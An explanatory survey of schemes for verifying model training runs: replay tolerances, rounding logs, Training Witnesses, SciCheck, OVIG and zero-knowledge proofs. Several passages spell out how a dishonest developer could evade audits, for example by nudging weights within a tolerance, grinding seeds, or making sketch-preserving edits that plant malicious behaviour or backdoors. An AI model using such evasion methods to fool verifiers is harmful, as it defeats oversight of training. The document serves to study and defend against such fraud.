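- *Parallel sums.* A graphics chip (GPU) divides a long sum among thousands of threads. Some fast programs add each thread's share to the total as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on timing. Chang and colleagues suspect one such program, in the part of the training step that computes gradients for the attention layers, but did not isolate it.
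- *Choice of algorithm.* Software libraries often have several ways of doing the same operation and may pick a different one on another occasion. Each way groups the additions differently.
- *Communication between chips.* When a batch is spread over many chips, their gradients have to be summed, and the layout of the system determines the grouping. Chang and colleagues changed only how eight chips divided up the stored data in one stage of fine-tuning. That stage ran three times as fast, and the final weights moved about a quarter as far as a new seed would have moved them. Much of that movement was ordinary noise, which also appeared when they repeated a run with the old layout.
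- *Different hardware.* Chips differ in the number and size of their computing units and in their memory, so they split up the same sum in different ways.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows that hardware is a separate problem from timing. With the right software settings, repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical results, but other types produced different models from the same seed and software.

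Srivastava and colleagues also found that the same seed could produce different random numbers on different GPUs. PyTorch, the software they used, produced the same numbers on all five types they tested as long as a program requested no more than 40,960 at a time. At 40,961, the oldest chip's numbers differed from the others', and from 69,633 upwards another chip's did too, because the chips divide large requests among threads differently. The researchers got around this by requesting the numbers in smaller portions and joining them, a method both sides have to agree on beforehand.

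### What a tolerance lets through

A verifier can accept small differences between runs, as the original Proof-of-Learning test did, but must then accept every result within the range of honest error. A dishonest developer can therefore choose a result within that range instead of leaving it to chance.

The DataDecide experiment suggests how much that choice matters. Suppose a verifier replays single steps and accepts a relative difference of 0.0000025, the amount by which honest runs differed after one step. A developer can nudge the weights by that amount at step 1 and train honestly afterward. Every later step will pass, yet the finished model may differ from the original nearly as much as if the developer had changed the seed. If the developer doesn't like the result, it can try another nudge. More spot checks won't help, because each step is within the tolerance.

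A developer can use random nudges to sample other models, but not to steer towards a particular one. The tolerance that allows these nudges can also hide small changes to the data, as it could in Proof-of-Learning. This problem grows with the length of the segment being replayed. Honest runs differed thousands of times more after 100 steps than after one, so a verifier who replays 100 steps at once needs a far looser tolerance.

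Badash and colleagues criticise schemes that treat hardware differences as too small to matter. Such schemes may work well when all parties are honest, but nobody has shown that they withstand a provider who deliberately exploits the differences. That is a good reason to want a replay that matches to the last bit, and there are several ways to get one.

### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues designed their scheme for a commercial service. A client pays a company to train a model, later becomes suspicious, and asks an auditor to repeat the training, perhaps on a different type of GPU. The scheme is "optimistic", meaning that nobody checks anything until a client complains.

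Differences between chips first appear in a number's last digits. The developer therefore computes with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each layer, which removes most of these differences. This is done both when the model makes a prediction and when the program works back through the layers to find the gradients. In the experiments, the chips computed with 64-bit numbers and rounded the results to 32 bits.

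Rounding fails when a value lies almost halfway between two permitted ones. Suppose the permitted values are whole numbers, and the developer's chip computes 2.4999 while the auditor's computes 2.5001. The developer rounds down to 2 and the auditor rounds up to 3, turning a tiny difference into a large one. To prevent this, the developer logs which way it rounds each value. The auditor reads "down" in the log and also uses 2.

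If the auditor copied every rounding decision, some results would be wrong. Suppose the developer's chip computes 3.0001, which rounds down to 3, and the auditor's chip computes 2.9999, which rounds up to 3. Copying "down" would give the auditor 2. To prevent this, the developer logs a direction only when the value is far enough from the rounded one, and otherwise writes "ignore". The method works if the chips never disagree by more than either the gap between two permitted values or twice the logging threshold. Srivastava and colleagues chose separate thresholds for different operations because convolutions, which involve many multiplications and additions, varied more between chips than normalization did.

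They tested the method on two models and every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch for 100 epochs, and fine-tuned the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2 on Shakespeare. In every pairing, the auditor obtained exactly the developer's weights. When they used rounding without the log, the weights diverged.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
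|---|---|---|
| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Developer's time per step | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time per step | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |

The main drawback is the amount of storage required. ResNet-50 took about 78,000 steps, so at 96 megabytes a step its log would fill about 7.5 terabytes, while the model's weights take up less than 100 megabytes. Of the roughly 456 million decisions logged at each step, the auditor needed only about 25 for corrections, but the developer can't tell in advance which ones will matter. In these two tasks, rounding more coarsely removed the need for corrections with little effect on model quality, but it slowed training.

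The prototype also differs from current practice. Large language models mostly train with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, on circuits built for those formats, and computing with extra digits loses much of the speed those circuits provide. Srivastava and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work.

### Searching for the first disputed step

Once an honest rerun reproduces the original results exactly, the developer and auditor can settle a dispute with very little communication. During training, the developer hashes the weights at regular intervals and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The auditor repeats the whole run, builds its own tree and compares the two roots, and the audit ends if they match.

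If the root hashes differ, the auditor works down the tree. At each level it compares hashes with the developer and follows a branch on which they disagree, until it reaches two neighbouring checkpoints where the hashes match at the first but differ at the second. With a hash every five steps, the ResNet-50 run has about 15,600 checkpoints, and 14 rounds are enough to find the disputed stretch. A judge then repeats those five steps from the last agreed checkpoint to determine who is right. A developer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

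The judge protects both sides, because an auditor can't just declare that the training was wrong. The auditor has to point to a place where somebody with little computing power can see the error. This search wouldn't work with ordinary nondeterminism. For the DataDecide runs, it would have ended at step 1 every time, even if both parties had done their work properly.

The scheme detects any departure that changes the weights, as long as one of the auditors is honest. But that auditor has to retrain the entire model, and each step takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as in ordinary training. This is reasonable for a client who has paid for fine-tuning and suspects fraud. Routine audits of the largest models would need far too much computing power, as Choi and colleagues pointed out.

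The log also lets a dishonest developer influence which model the training run produces. If the developer knows the auditor's type of GPU, it can work out which values will fall close to a rounding boundary there and choose the rounding direction that suits it. With n such values, it has up to 2ⁿ models to choose from. Srivastava and colleagues expect little harm from this, because all of those models still come from the agreed data and settings. In their measurements, changing the GPU moved the weights by 1.1 on average, while changing the data order moved them by 133.2. A client who would accept any data order has little reason to worry about the much smaller effect of rounding.

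That comparison may not hold for longer runs. In the DataDecide reruns, hardware noise alone eventually moved the weights 94 percent as far as a new seed did. A developer who can choose rounding directions early in such a run could get models about as varied as those from different seeds, though each one would take another training run to evaluate. The auditor can limit these choices by following the log only where the auditor's own value is also close to the rounding boundary. Coarser rounding should make such cases rarer.

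### Imitating the developer's chip

Two years later, Srivastava and Boneh, with Erez Badash and Ilan Komargodski, introduced a new system, Hawkeye, that leaves the developer's training unchanged. The auditor uses an ordinary processor to imitate the arithmetic of the developer's GPU bit for bit, and needs to know only which GPU the developer used.

The difficulty lies in the Tensor Cores, the parts of an Nvidia GPU that multiply matrices. They work on blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, and each entry of the result is the sum of a running total and 16 products. Published standards define a single addition or multiplication, but Nvidia doesn't fully document the order in which a Tensor Core adds these 17 numbers or how it rounds along the way.

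Badash and colleagues worked this out from the results of specially chosen sums. To find the order of addition, they filled a group of positions with huge numbers that cancel one another and put tiny numbers everywhere else. If the chip adds up that group separately, the huge numbers cancel before they are combined with the tiny ones, and the tiny ones are preserved. Otherwise, some of the tiny numbers are lost to rounding. They recovered the order by trying every possible group. Other tests revealed how many digits the chip keeps and what it does with the rest.

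Two generations of chips add the products of 16-bit numbers differently. The Ampere generation adds the running total and the first eight products, and then adds the other eight. The later Hopper generation adds everything in one stage and keeps one more binary digit. Both cut off excess digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

These rules can be used to predict when the chips will give different answers. Suppose the first two products are 65,504 and −65,504, the last is 0.0001, and the rest are zero. An Ampere chip cancels the two large numbers in its first stage, which leaves an answer of about 0.0001. A Hopper chip lines up all the numbers with the largest before adding them, which pushes the small number beyond the digits the chip keeps, so the answer is 0.

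The group wrote simulators for three chip generations and three number formats and compared them with the real hardware on 100,000 random blocks. Every result matched to the last bit. They also report complete success on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices.

Hawkeye has not yet reproduced a whole model. Badash and colleagues have not reverse-engineered some details of attention and convolution, and they have tested only Nvidia chips. The simulation is also slow, though they argue that an auditor needs to repeat a computation only once. The slowness would be a serious limitation for rerunning a full training run, but a much smaller one for rerunning a few sampled steps.

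More fundamentally, Hawkeye can reproduce a type of chip's order of operations only if that order is fixed. It can't recover an order that depended on which of a thousand threads happened to finish first, so the developer still has to use software that avoids such races.

### Fixing the order on every machine

Gensyn is a company that wants to let clients train models on a network of machines they don't trust. Its 2025 protocol, Verde, gives the same job to several providers. If their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step, then to one operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and recomputes only that operation. The client gets the right result as long as at least one provider is honest.

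Verde uses RepOps, a library of reproducible operators that performs the additions in each operation in the same order on all supported hardware. Honest providers therefore get bit-for-bit identical results without a rounding log. The referee does less computation than the judge in the 2024 scheme, who has to repeat at least one full training step.

Using the same order of additions on every chip sacrifices some speed, because the fastest order differs from chip to chip and manufacturers' own software varies the order to suit. Badash and colleagues note that switching off nondeterministic features often slows computation considerably. An agreement that named one type of chip for replay could avoid part of this slowdown, since the operators would need to be reproducible only on that chip.

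### What determinism costs

Estimates of the overhead vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Hatta cites work by the company Thinking Machines Lab on inference, or running a finished model. A server groups users' requests into batches of varying size, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, so the same question can get different answers. The company wrote operations that give the same result whatever the batch size and obtained 1,000 identical outputs in a row. The first version had an overhead of about 61.5 percent, which another team, SGLang, later reduced to about 34 percent.

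These figures probably overstate the slowdown for training, where the developer sets the batch size in advance and can keep it constant. Two developers that use deterministic software for production training reportedly have far lower overhead. DeepSeek is said to describe it as minimal, and Thinking Machines to put it at about 5 percent. If 5 percent is typical, a run that would have lasted 100 days takes 105. Every run that might face an audit is slowed, including honest ones, but the slowdown seems small enough that a rule could require deterministic software.

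There is also evidence that exact reproduction works outside the laboratory. Hatta describes a 2022 method that records a run's random choices for replay and patches the operations that vary, which Chen and colleagues used to reproduce six open-source models and one commercial model exactly. However, according to PyTorch's documentation, the right settings let a developer repeat training on one platform and one version of the software, but PyTorch does not guarantee the same result on another type of GPU or after an update.

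### One component is enough to break it

Sceptical engineers object that exact replay requires every part of the system to be deterministic, including the framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler, every custom operation and the entire data pipeline. Some operations have no deterministic version, and some of the software belongs to vendors who don't release the code. An update to any part can also break exact replay without warning. They conclude that demonstrations on single models are weak evidence that exact replay would work at a company running thousands of different jobs on a large and changing fleet.

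The experiments above partly support this objection. Srivastava and colleagues had controlled rounding when they found that the random number generator varied between chips. In the Proof-of-Learning experiments, deterministic settings removed only about two fifths of the drift over a full run. Chang and colleagues had the right code, seed and data for the DataDecide runs but could not recover the library versions.

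But a verifier only needs to repeat parts of particular runs under their original conditions, so the whole fleet doesn't have to stay reproducible forever. A developer can preserve those conditions by storing the complete software image, with its compiled libraries and a record of which algorithm each operation used, and by including a digest of the image in its commitment. It also has to record how it divided the work among chips, and somebody has to keep a few machines of the same type. If one operation can't be made deterministic, the developer could log that operation's results and keep everything else exact. That log would be much smaller than a log of every rounding decision, but the verifier would have to check the logged results with a tolerance, which would give the developer back some freedom to vary them.

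Hardware faults are harder to plan for. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number, and in an exact replay one flipped bit makes an honest segment fail. The verifier can't tell from the mismatch alone whether a fault or fraud caused it. If the verifier excuses one bad segment in a thousand, a dishonest developer knows how many it can falsify. It is better for the developer to repeat some segments during training and redo any that don't match before committing to the next checkpoint. This takes more computation, and it can't catch every fault unless the developer repeats the entire run.

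## Recording every step and replaying a few: Training Witnesses and SciCheck

A verifier who reruns a developer's training has to match the original chips and software, or allow for the differences. Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma built for research papers and public leaderboards, largely avoids this problem by replaying steps on the developer's own machine, moments after the original computation. A program running alongside the training writes a short record of every step, repeats about one step in a hundred and signs the results. The verifier reads these records instead of rerunning any training.

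Two other systems from 2026, SciCheck and OVIG, have outsiders do the replaying. This takes more work, but the verifier doesn't have to trust a program on the developer's computer.

### The parties and the opening record

Training Witnesses has three parties: the developer, the verifier and a prover, which is the recording program. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer is malicious, controls the scripts, data, memory and storage, and may collude with most of the prover. Only a small core of the prover, the attestation engine, has to be trustworthy. It holds the signing keys and the secret values that determine which steps the prover replays.

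The verifier receives the initial weights and optimizer state in full. The first record contains a hash of this starting state, a timestamp, the replay probability, a number valid for only one session, and a hash of the training function. The record is signed with a long-lived key.

The training function, which computes a single step, contains the architecture, the loss and the update rule, so its hash commits the developer to those settings. The learning-rate schedule counts as part of the optimizer state, which has its own hash. The prover uses the training framework, JAX or PyTorch, to export the function as a self-contained compiled program, which can't read a hidden file of extra training data. The prover also measures the program's size, because a developer could otherwise store the extra data inside it.

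The developer can keep the function secret from the verifier. The verifier then learns that the same function governed the whole run, but not which settings it contained.

The scheme constrains seeds and data less. A developer who supplies seeds along with the batches can pick a new seed at every step after seeing how the run is going. The developer can also choose data during the run, because the prover hashes each batch only when the run reaches it. The records therefore establish what happened at each step, but not that the developer planned it in advance.

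### What the prover does at each step

1. Before the update, the prover records a sketch of the weights (a short numerical summary), a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the batch.
2. The developer's program computes the update, and the prover records the sketch and hash of the new state.
3. The prover combines these entries with the previous record and a secret value, and turns the result into a random-looking number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than the replay probability, it replays the step.
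4. In a replay, the prover runs the committed function on the old state and the recorded batch. It compares the sketch of the resulting weights, the entire optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.
5. The prover signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record and the public key for the next one. It then replaces its secret key.

The developer has to finish a step before the draw, so it can't cheat only on steps that nobody will replay. Altering an old record would change its hash and break the link to the next record. The verifier also checks that each step starts from the state where the previous step ended.

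A second set of hashes, called fingerprints, lets the verifier search the training text. The prover records a fingerprint for every run of L consecutive tokens. For example, if L is 3 and the tokens are numbered 3, 1 and 4, then with a base of 10 and a divisor of 97, the fingerprint is the remainder of 314 divided by 97, which is 23. A real system uses a much larger divisor, so that different passages rarely share a fingerprint. A verifier who suspects that a test question was in the training data computes the question's fingerprints and looks for them in the records.

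This search finds only exact copies. A developer who trained on a reworded test question could truthfully show that the original wording never appeared. The fingerprints also reveal some information about private data, since anyone who has a document can test whether the developer used it.

### Why a hidden change can't be sparse

At every step, the prover computes a few weighted sums for each row of a weight matrix, using fixed random coefficients, and hashes the sums. Writing out all the weights each time would make the record far too long.

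Suppose a row of three weights, a, b and c, is checked with the single sum 2a + 3b + 5c. Changing only one weight changes the sum, but a cheater can raise a by 3 and lower b by 2 without changing it. That same change would raise a second sum, a − b + 4c, by 5. To keep both sums the same, the cheater has to alter all three weights, for example by −17, +3 and +5.

More generally, if the prover computes l sums for a row, any change that leaves all of them intact must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. The change can be written as a row vector δ and the coefficients as a matrix Q with l columns, so the sketch misses the change when δQ = 0. If δ had l or fewer nonzero entries, this equation would make some set of at most l rows of Q linearly dependent. But with random coefficients, every set of l rows is almost always linearly independent, a property called full spark.

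Comparing one random weight is more likely to catch a change that is spread over more weights, but the chance can still be tiny. If a row has 4,000 weights and the prover computes 40 sums, the smallest change that the sums miss alters 41 weights. In a model with 2 billion weights, a single random comparison finds one of those 41 about once in 50 million tries.

Training on the wrong batch normally leaves much clearer evidence. It changes the sums and, with most optimizers, also the optimizer's running averages, which the prover compares in full. The small invisible change is mainly a danger if the developer edits the weights directly and keeps the optimizer state correct.

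The prover hashes the optimizer state differently, because this hash is only needed to confirm that each step starts from the state the previous step produced. Each round of the hash uses fresh secret random numbers, and two different states give the same result with a probability of at most one half. The probability that they match in every one of 20 rounds is below one in a million.

### The two theorems and what they assume

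Call a step invalid if its recorded result differs from what the committed function would produce, and let I be the number of invalid steps. Liu and Sharma's completeness theorem covers honest developers:

Pr[accept | I = 0 and the final model is in the records] = 1.

Their soundness theorem covers dishonest ones:

Pr[accept | I ≥ k] ≤ εᵏ,

where ε is the highest probability with which any single invalid step can escape. They also prove that a developer has only a negligible chance of passing off a model that isn't in the records.

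The value of ε depends on the kind of cheating. When a false step changes the optimizer state, ε is 1 − p, where p is the replay probability, and the spot-check formula applies as usual. When the developer makes a small invisible edit to the weights, the bound is

ε = 1 − p · (l + 1)/N,

where N is the number of weights. With p at 1 percent, 41 altered weights and N at 2 billion, ε is so close to 1 that even 100,000 such edits would have a guaranteed chance of detection of only about 1 in 50,000. The theorem therefore offers very little protection against this kind of edit, and the case for the sketch rests on experiments.

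Both theorems assume that the hashes and signatures are secure and that the attestation engine behaves as designed. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic for the sketch, which computers don't do. Honest replays have to reproduce the original results, so nondeterministic operations on the developer's own machine would cause false alarms. In a short run with 100 million weights, the training loss was bit-for-bit identical with and without the recorder.

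A developer also gets only one attempt per session number, and an aborted run counts as a failure. Liu and Sharma suggest that at a 1 percent replay rate, a cheater would need about 100 complete runs to get one that passes. That estimate is too high for small frauds, which can pass within a few attempts. The scheme therefore needs someone to enforce the limit on attempts.

Finally, the scheme assumes that the developer hasn't hidden information in the starting weights. This is a serious gap for fine-tuning, because a developer could train on forbidden data first, present the result as the starting model and then record an honest run. The verifier would have the starting weights but no reliable way to tell what data they had been trained on. A committed seed would close this gap only for models trained from scratch.

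### Tests from 100 million to 2 billion weights

Liu and Sharma substituted, added and removed training text while the prover replayed 1 percent of the steps. Detection rates closely matched the theory, and detection was nearly certain at the amounts of false data that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model. But the tests spread the false data evenly over the run. If a developer could fit the same data into ten steps, the developer would escape detection 90 percent of the time. The tests don't show whether data this concentrated would still have the desired effect.

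They also attacked the sketch directly, using a model with 100 million weights. An optimizer searched for altered weights that preserved the sketch and the model's behaviour on ordinary text but changed its behaviour on a chosen set of malicious sequences. In one version, they allowed only changes that in theory don't affect the sketch. The prover still detected every altered model they report, and the more closely an attack preserved the sketch, the less it could change behaviour on the malicious text without also changing it on other text.

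This is encouraging, but rounding errors presumably caused the detections in the restricted version, since those changes would not affect the sketch in exact arithmetic. An attacker who handled rounding better might be detected less often. Liu and Sharma claim only that the sketch resists "trivial" attacks of this type.

The recorder adds fairly little overhead. On a model with 2.02 billion weights, divided between two Nvidia H100 chips, training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory. The recorder's main work is copying the optimizer state in case the prover has to replay the step, and much of this copying can happen while the chips are exchanging data. The prover could also save the state less often and retrain from the last saved copy when necessary. If saving a state takes as long as replaying a step, and 1 percent of steps are replayed, it is best to save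 about every 14 steps.

The verifier needs only a single processor core to process the records as they arrive, and it doesn't have to store the whole file. The overhead figures come from measurements on two chips, though, while the largest training runs use many thousands.

### Open data and open weights

The checks outsiders can run depend on how much the developer releases. If they have both the model and the training data, they can confirm that the developer trained it on only the declared data and that those data didn't include the test questions. If they have only the model, they can still search the records for the test questions, but they can't confirm what the training data were. Liu and Sharma list neither check as possible for a model offered only through an online interface.

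Their leaderboard compares the fingerprints with known public collections of text and shows which ones match. It can also display signed test inputs and outputs, but it doesn't check the scoring, so a developer could post an inflated score beside a valid training record.

### The program that nobody may forge or copy

The greatest weakness is the attestation engine. In the version that Liu and Sharma analyse mathematically, a zero-knowledge virtual machine runs the engine and proves that the engine ran correctly. That would slow the system down, so the practical version hides the engine inside an obfuscated program on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge the program's behaviour, copy its code for use elsewhere or modify it without spoiling the records.

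White-box cryptography hides secrets in software that the attacker fully controls. According to *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021), a study of encryption in chip-design software, its two main security goals are to stop the attacker from extracting the key and to stop them from taking the code out of its application and using it elsewhere. A program that meets only the first goal may offer no security, because someone who can run a copy doesn't need the key.

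Such programs have a poor record. *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* (2020) describes contests in 2017 and 2019 in which designers hid keys in implementations of AES, a standard cipher. Attackers extracted the key from every entry within days or weeks. Later contests used signing keys, which are closer to what Training Witnesses requires. The final scoreboard published by WhibOx (2024), which runs the contests, shows that the top team of attackers broke 46 entries and two others broke more than 30 each.

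Training Witnesses changes its session keys at every step, so a key stolen late in a run wouldn't reveal the earlier ones. But trust in every session depends on the long-lived key behind the opening record. Someone who obtained the engine's secrets could sign false records and predict which steps the prover would replay. A higher replay rate wouldn't help, since the replays run on the same compromised machine and the verifier does none of its own.

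The engine also shares a running Python process with the developer's code. It fingerprints its own functions before each call and refuses certain operations, but Liu and Sharma call this protection "best-effort". For their security test, they gave the software to a coding agent running the Kimi K3 model and told it to produce a valid but false record. The agent failed after eight hours. Liu and Sharma acknowledge that this was not a professional audit. A company with a valuable secret could spend months trying to forge a record.

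One repair is to use the zero-knowledge version and accept the slowdown. Another is to run the engine on hardware that the verifier trusts. The verifier could also make the random draw itself. The software already sends records to the leaderboard during training, so the server could announce whether a step needs a replay only after receiving that step's record. This would stop the developer from predicting the draw, but a trustworthy party with access to the weights and data would still have to perform the replay.

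### SciCheck: a blueprint and a second training run

In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues have another scientist verify the training run. Researchers seldom know the right settings until they have tried several, so SciCheck lets them experiment in private first. When one candidate looks ready, the researcher posts a blueprint listing the dataset, architecture, hyperparameters and procedure to a public ledger, and only then starts the run to be verified. The ledger keeps every blueprint and its verdict, including the rejected ones.

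The verifying scientist trains a reference model from the same blueprint. At each step both scientists record 13 statistics about the gradient and weights, plus one for each layer. A small neural network, the judge, learns what the reference run looks like and searches the submitted statistics for anomalies.

Another check uses a quantity called the effective signal,

η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²),

where ḡ is the mean of the gradient's entries and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose a saboteur reverses the sign of a random share s of the entries. Their average square stays the same, but their mean shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2s, so η falls to (1 − 2s)² of its honest value. Reversing 10 percent of the entries leaves 64 percent of the signal, and reversing 30 percent leaves 16 percent. The verifier rejects a run with less than 40 percent of the reference run's signal.

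These statistics come from the researcher, who can invent them. Nguyen and colleagues fabricated runs by stopping training early and filling in the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics. No statistical detector they tried could reliably distinguish these runs from honest ones. The best detector ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one only 56 percent of the time.

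The verifier therefore also replays ten random segments of 50 steps each, starting from checkpoints the researcher committed to. Like Choi and colleagues, the verifier measures each replay's error relative to how far the weights moved. If the researcher invented a segment by recording the same weights at both ends, its error is 1.

Nguyen and colleagues tried this on 1,620 submitted runs of three small networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights:

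| | Simple classifier | Image classifier | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Runs with reversed gradients or corrupted data accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with 10% fabricated accepted | 38% | 47% | 31% |
| Runs with 30% fabricated accepted | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Runs with half fabricated accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The replays accounted for nearly all of the detection. On the image classifier, they performed slightly better without the signal check, which added false alarms. That network also had the loosest tolerances, up to 0.84, because its operations weren't reproducible to the last bit. One fabricated run passed even though the verifier had drawn a partly false segment to replay. The researcher had computed 35 of the segment's 50 steps, so the error was 0.58, within the tolerance of 0.65.

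Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as retraining the model. For a simple classifier with 300,000 weights, retraining took 24.8 seconds and verification took 51.6 seconds, of which the replays took 0.38. Because the judge added little, a verifier could reasonably drop it and keep the replays, but the verifier would still have to do some training of its own to set the tolerance.

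To save storage, the researcher commits to one epoch at a time, learns which segments the verifier wants and deletes the others. But once all ten segments have been drawn, the researcher knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the researcher can't use early draws to predict later ones. They haven't yet built the system's ledger.

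### OVIG: comparing gradients after a replay

In *OVIG*, a client that pays for fine-tuning fixes the starting model, data, settings and seeds. The provider commits to its saved states only after training. Public randomness then selects which intervals of the run a committee replays.

The committee computes two gradients on the same batch, one at the final weights it reached and one at the final weights the provider claimed, and compares these gradients instead of the weights themselves. It sorts the differences between the gradients by size and checks them at 23 percentiles. The difference at each percentile must stay below three times a value derived from honest replays on ten types of GPU.

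The first reason for this design is that gradients are more sensitive to errors in directions where the loss curves sharply. For a small difference in weights, δ, the gradients differ by approximately Hδ, where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, an error in the first direction changes the gradient 100 times as much as an equal error in the second. A plain distance between the weights is the same for both errors. The second reason is that a single distance can hide a few large errors among millions of tiny ones, while the percentiles show both.

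Even before the researchers tripled them, the limits rejected at most 0.433 percent of honest steps. With the tripled limits, the highest rejection rate after a change of configuration was 1.1 percent, when the researchers calibrated on mathematics problems and then trained on general instructions.

The researchers tried four shortcuts, such as dropping a tenth of each batch or secretly using lower precision. The check rejected every altered interval. In a harder test, the provider knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as those limits allowed. Without a check, this changed 86 of 100 targeted answers from Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. With the gradient check it changed none, even when each replay covered 2,000 steps. A check based on the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, blocked all the changes in one-step replays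 but none in 2,000-step replays. So the gradient check seems to avoid much of the usual problem with long replays.

*OVIG* also reports that a memorization check modelled on Choi and colleagues' work missed 86 percent of these attacks. The comparison used only one part of their protocol, which also replays segments.

These detection rates apply only to intervals that the committee opens. In the configuration that *OVIG* recommends, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals, and five committee members each replay 25 of them. This adds 14.3 percent to the training computation, excluding the initial calibration. The provider stores 46 gigabytes, whereas saving every step would take about 90 terabytes. These figures are for fine-tuning 24.9 million of the model's weights with a simple optimizer that keeps no running averages, so other set-ups would need more storage.

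A single false interval goes undetected 95 percent of the time, so the scheme relies on a deposit to deter fraud. For the example above, the researchers calculate a deposit of $493, but the amount must grow with what the provider could gain. At a detection rate of 5 percent and a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, the deposit must be about 21 times the private value of the fraud, minus the provider's fee. If a hidden backdoor were worth $1 million to somebody, the deposit would have to be roughly $21 million.

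### False claims that still pass

| False claim | Training Witnesses | SciCheck | OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No part of the run used undeclared data" | One false step escapes 99% of the time at 1% replay | One false segment escapes 88–98.5% of the time | One false interval escapes 95% of the time at a 5% audit rate |
| "This model came out of the recorded run" | Checked against the final record | Can pass, because nothing yet links the segments to each other or to the submitted model | Checked against the committed states |
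| "The starting weights contain nothing undeclared" | Can pass if the hidden training came before the first record | Can pass, because the checks begin with the submitted run | The provider can't change them, but the client can misdescribe where they came from |
| "This was the only run" | Can pass if earlier runs were private | Can pass, because private experiments are allowed | The provider can't choose the seed, but the client can |

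Nguyen and colleagues describe a simple fix for SciCheck's gap in the second row. The verifier would check that each segment starts with the weights the previous one ended with, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model.

OVIG also doesn't cover direct attacks on the optimizer state or deviations too small to show in the gradients, and it fails if most of the committee is dishonest. SciCheck similarly assumes that the verifying scientist follows the rules and doesn't collude with the researcher.

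The claim about a single run needs a different remedy because both schemes leave room for seed grinding. SciCheck's blueprint doesn't list a seed, and Training Witnesses lets the developer supply seeds as it goes. If the blueprint or the opening record required the seed to come from a later beacon value, a developer couldn't repeat its best private run under observation.

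## Proving that a run followed its committed settings without revealing it

Replay either exposes the developer's data and weights to an outsider or, as in Training Witnesses, requires the verifier to trust a program on the developer's machine. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer does all the extra computation and hands over a short file. The file lets the verifier check that the committed data and settings lead to the committed weights, without revealing anything else. The verifier also doesn't need the same type of chip as the developer. The obstacle is how much computation the developer has to do.

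### One training step as equations

Proof systems work with whole numbers. They can check additions and multiplications, and whether a number appears in a fixed table, but they can't divide directly. The developer therefore multiplies every quantity by a scale factor, rounds it, and writes the training step as a list of equations and conditions, called constraints. Cryptographers call the list a circuit.

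Take the one-weight model used earlier, which predicts its weight w for every example x and has the gradient w − x. Suppose w is 5.00, x is 2.32 and the learning rate is 0.1. With a scale factor of 100, the weight becomes W = 500 and the example X = 232. The constraints are

G = W − X

2G + 10 = 20B + R, with 0 ≤ R < 20

W′ = W − B.

Here G is the gradient, 268, and B is the update, which should be a tenth of G, or 26.8. The middle line forces B to be that value rounded to the nearest whole number. Its left side is 546, so B = 27 leaves a remainder R of 6. A developer who wrote B = 26 would need R = 26, which is out of range. The new weight is 473, which represents 4.73.

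This rounding rule comes from ZKAudit, a system for auditing secret data and models that Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) present in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. Earlier circuits for running neural networks rounded down. In training, the learning rate makes many updates tiny, and rounding down turns any positive update smaller than one unit into zero. In tests on three image classifiers, accuracy was 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points lower with rounding down than with ZKAudit's rule.

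More constraints tie these numbers to the commitments. W must match the digest of the current weights, X must belong to the committed dataset, the learning rate must match the committed settings, and W′ must match the next digest. A real network needs far more constraints of the same kind, plus tables for functions such as the exponential.

### Checking numbers the verifier can't see

The developer encodes the numbers in the circuit as polynomials that satisfy a certain identity only if every constraint holds. It commits to the polynomials, and only then learns a random point at which it must show that the identity holds. If a constraint fails, the two sides of the identity are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree one million agree at most at a million points. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses a number system with about 10⁷⁶ points, so a false proof has almost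 no chance of passing. A hash of the commitment usually supplies the random point, so the verifier doesn't have to take part. Additional random terms hide the numbers.

Unlike spot checks, this test covers everything in the circuit. Even a single false step among a million invalidates the proof, so a proof of a whole run can support the claim that a certain document was not used in it.

To cover a whole run, the developer proves for each step that the committed settings turned one digest of the weights into the next. It then replaces each pair of neighbouring proofs with a single proof that both passed verification. Fourteen rounds reduce 10,000 step proofs to one.

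### Verifiable fine-tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, from October 2025, applies this method to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weight matrices and trains two narrow matrices alongside each one. For a 4,096-by-4,096 frozen matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, the two narrow matrices at rank 8 (eight numbers wide) have 65,536 in total. The developer therefore has far fewer updates to prove, but must still prove the calculations that use the frozen weights.

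Before training, the developer publishes digests of the starting weights, the dataset and a manifest. Each entry in the dataset's Merkle tree includes the example's source, licence and preprocessing. The manifest lists:

- the permitted data sources and filters;
- the rule for drawing batches, including how to seed it;
- the position and rank of the trainable matrices;
- the optimizer's constants and the learning-rate schedule;
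- the largest permitted approximation errors.

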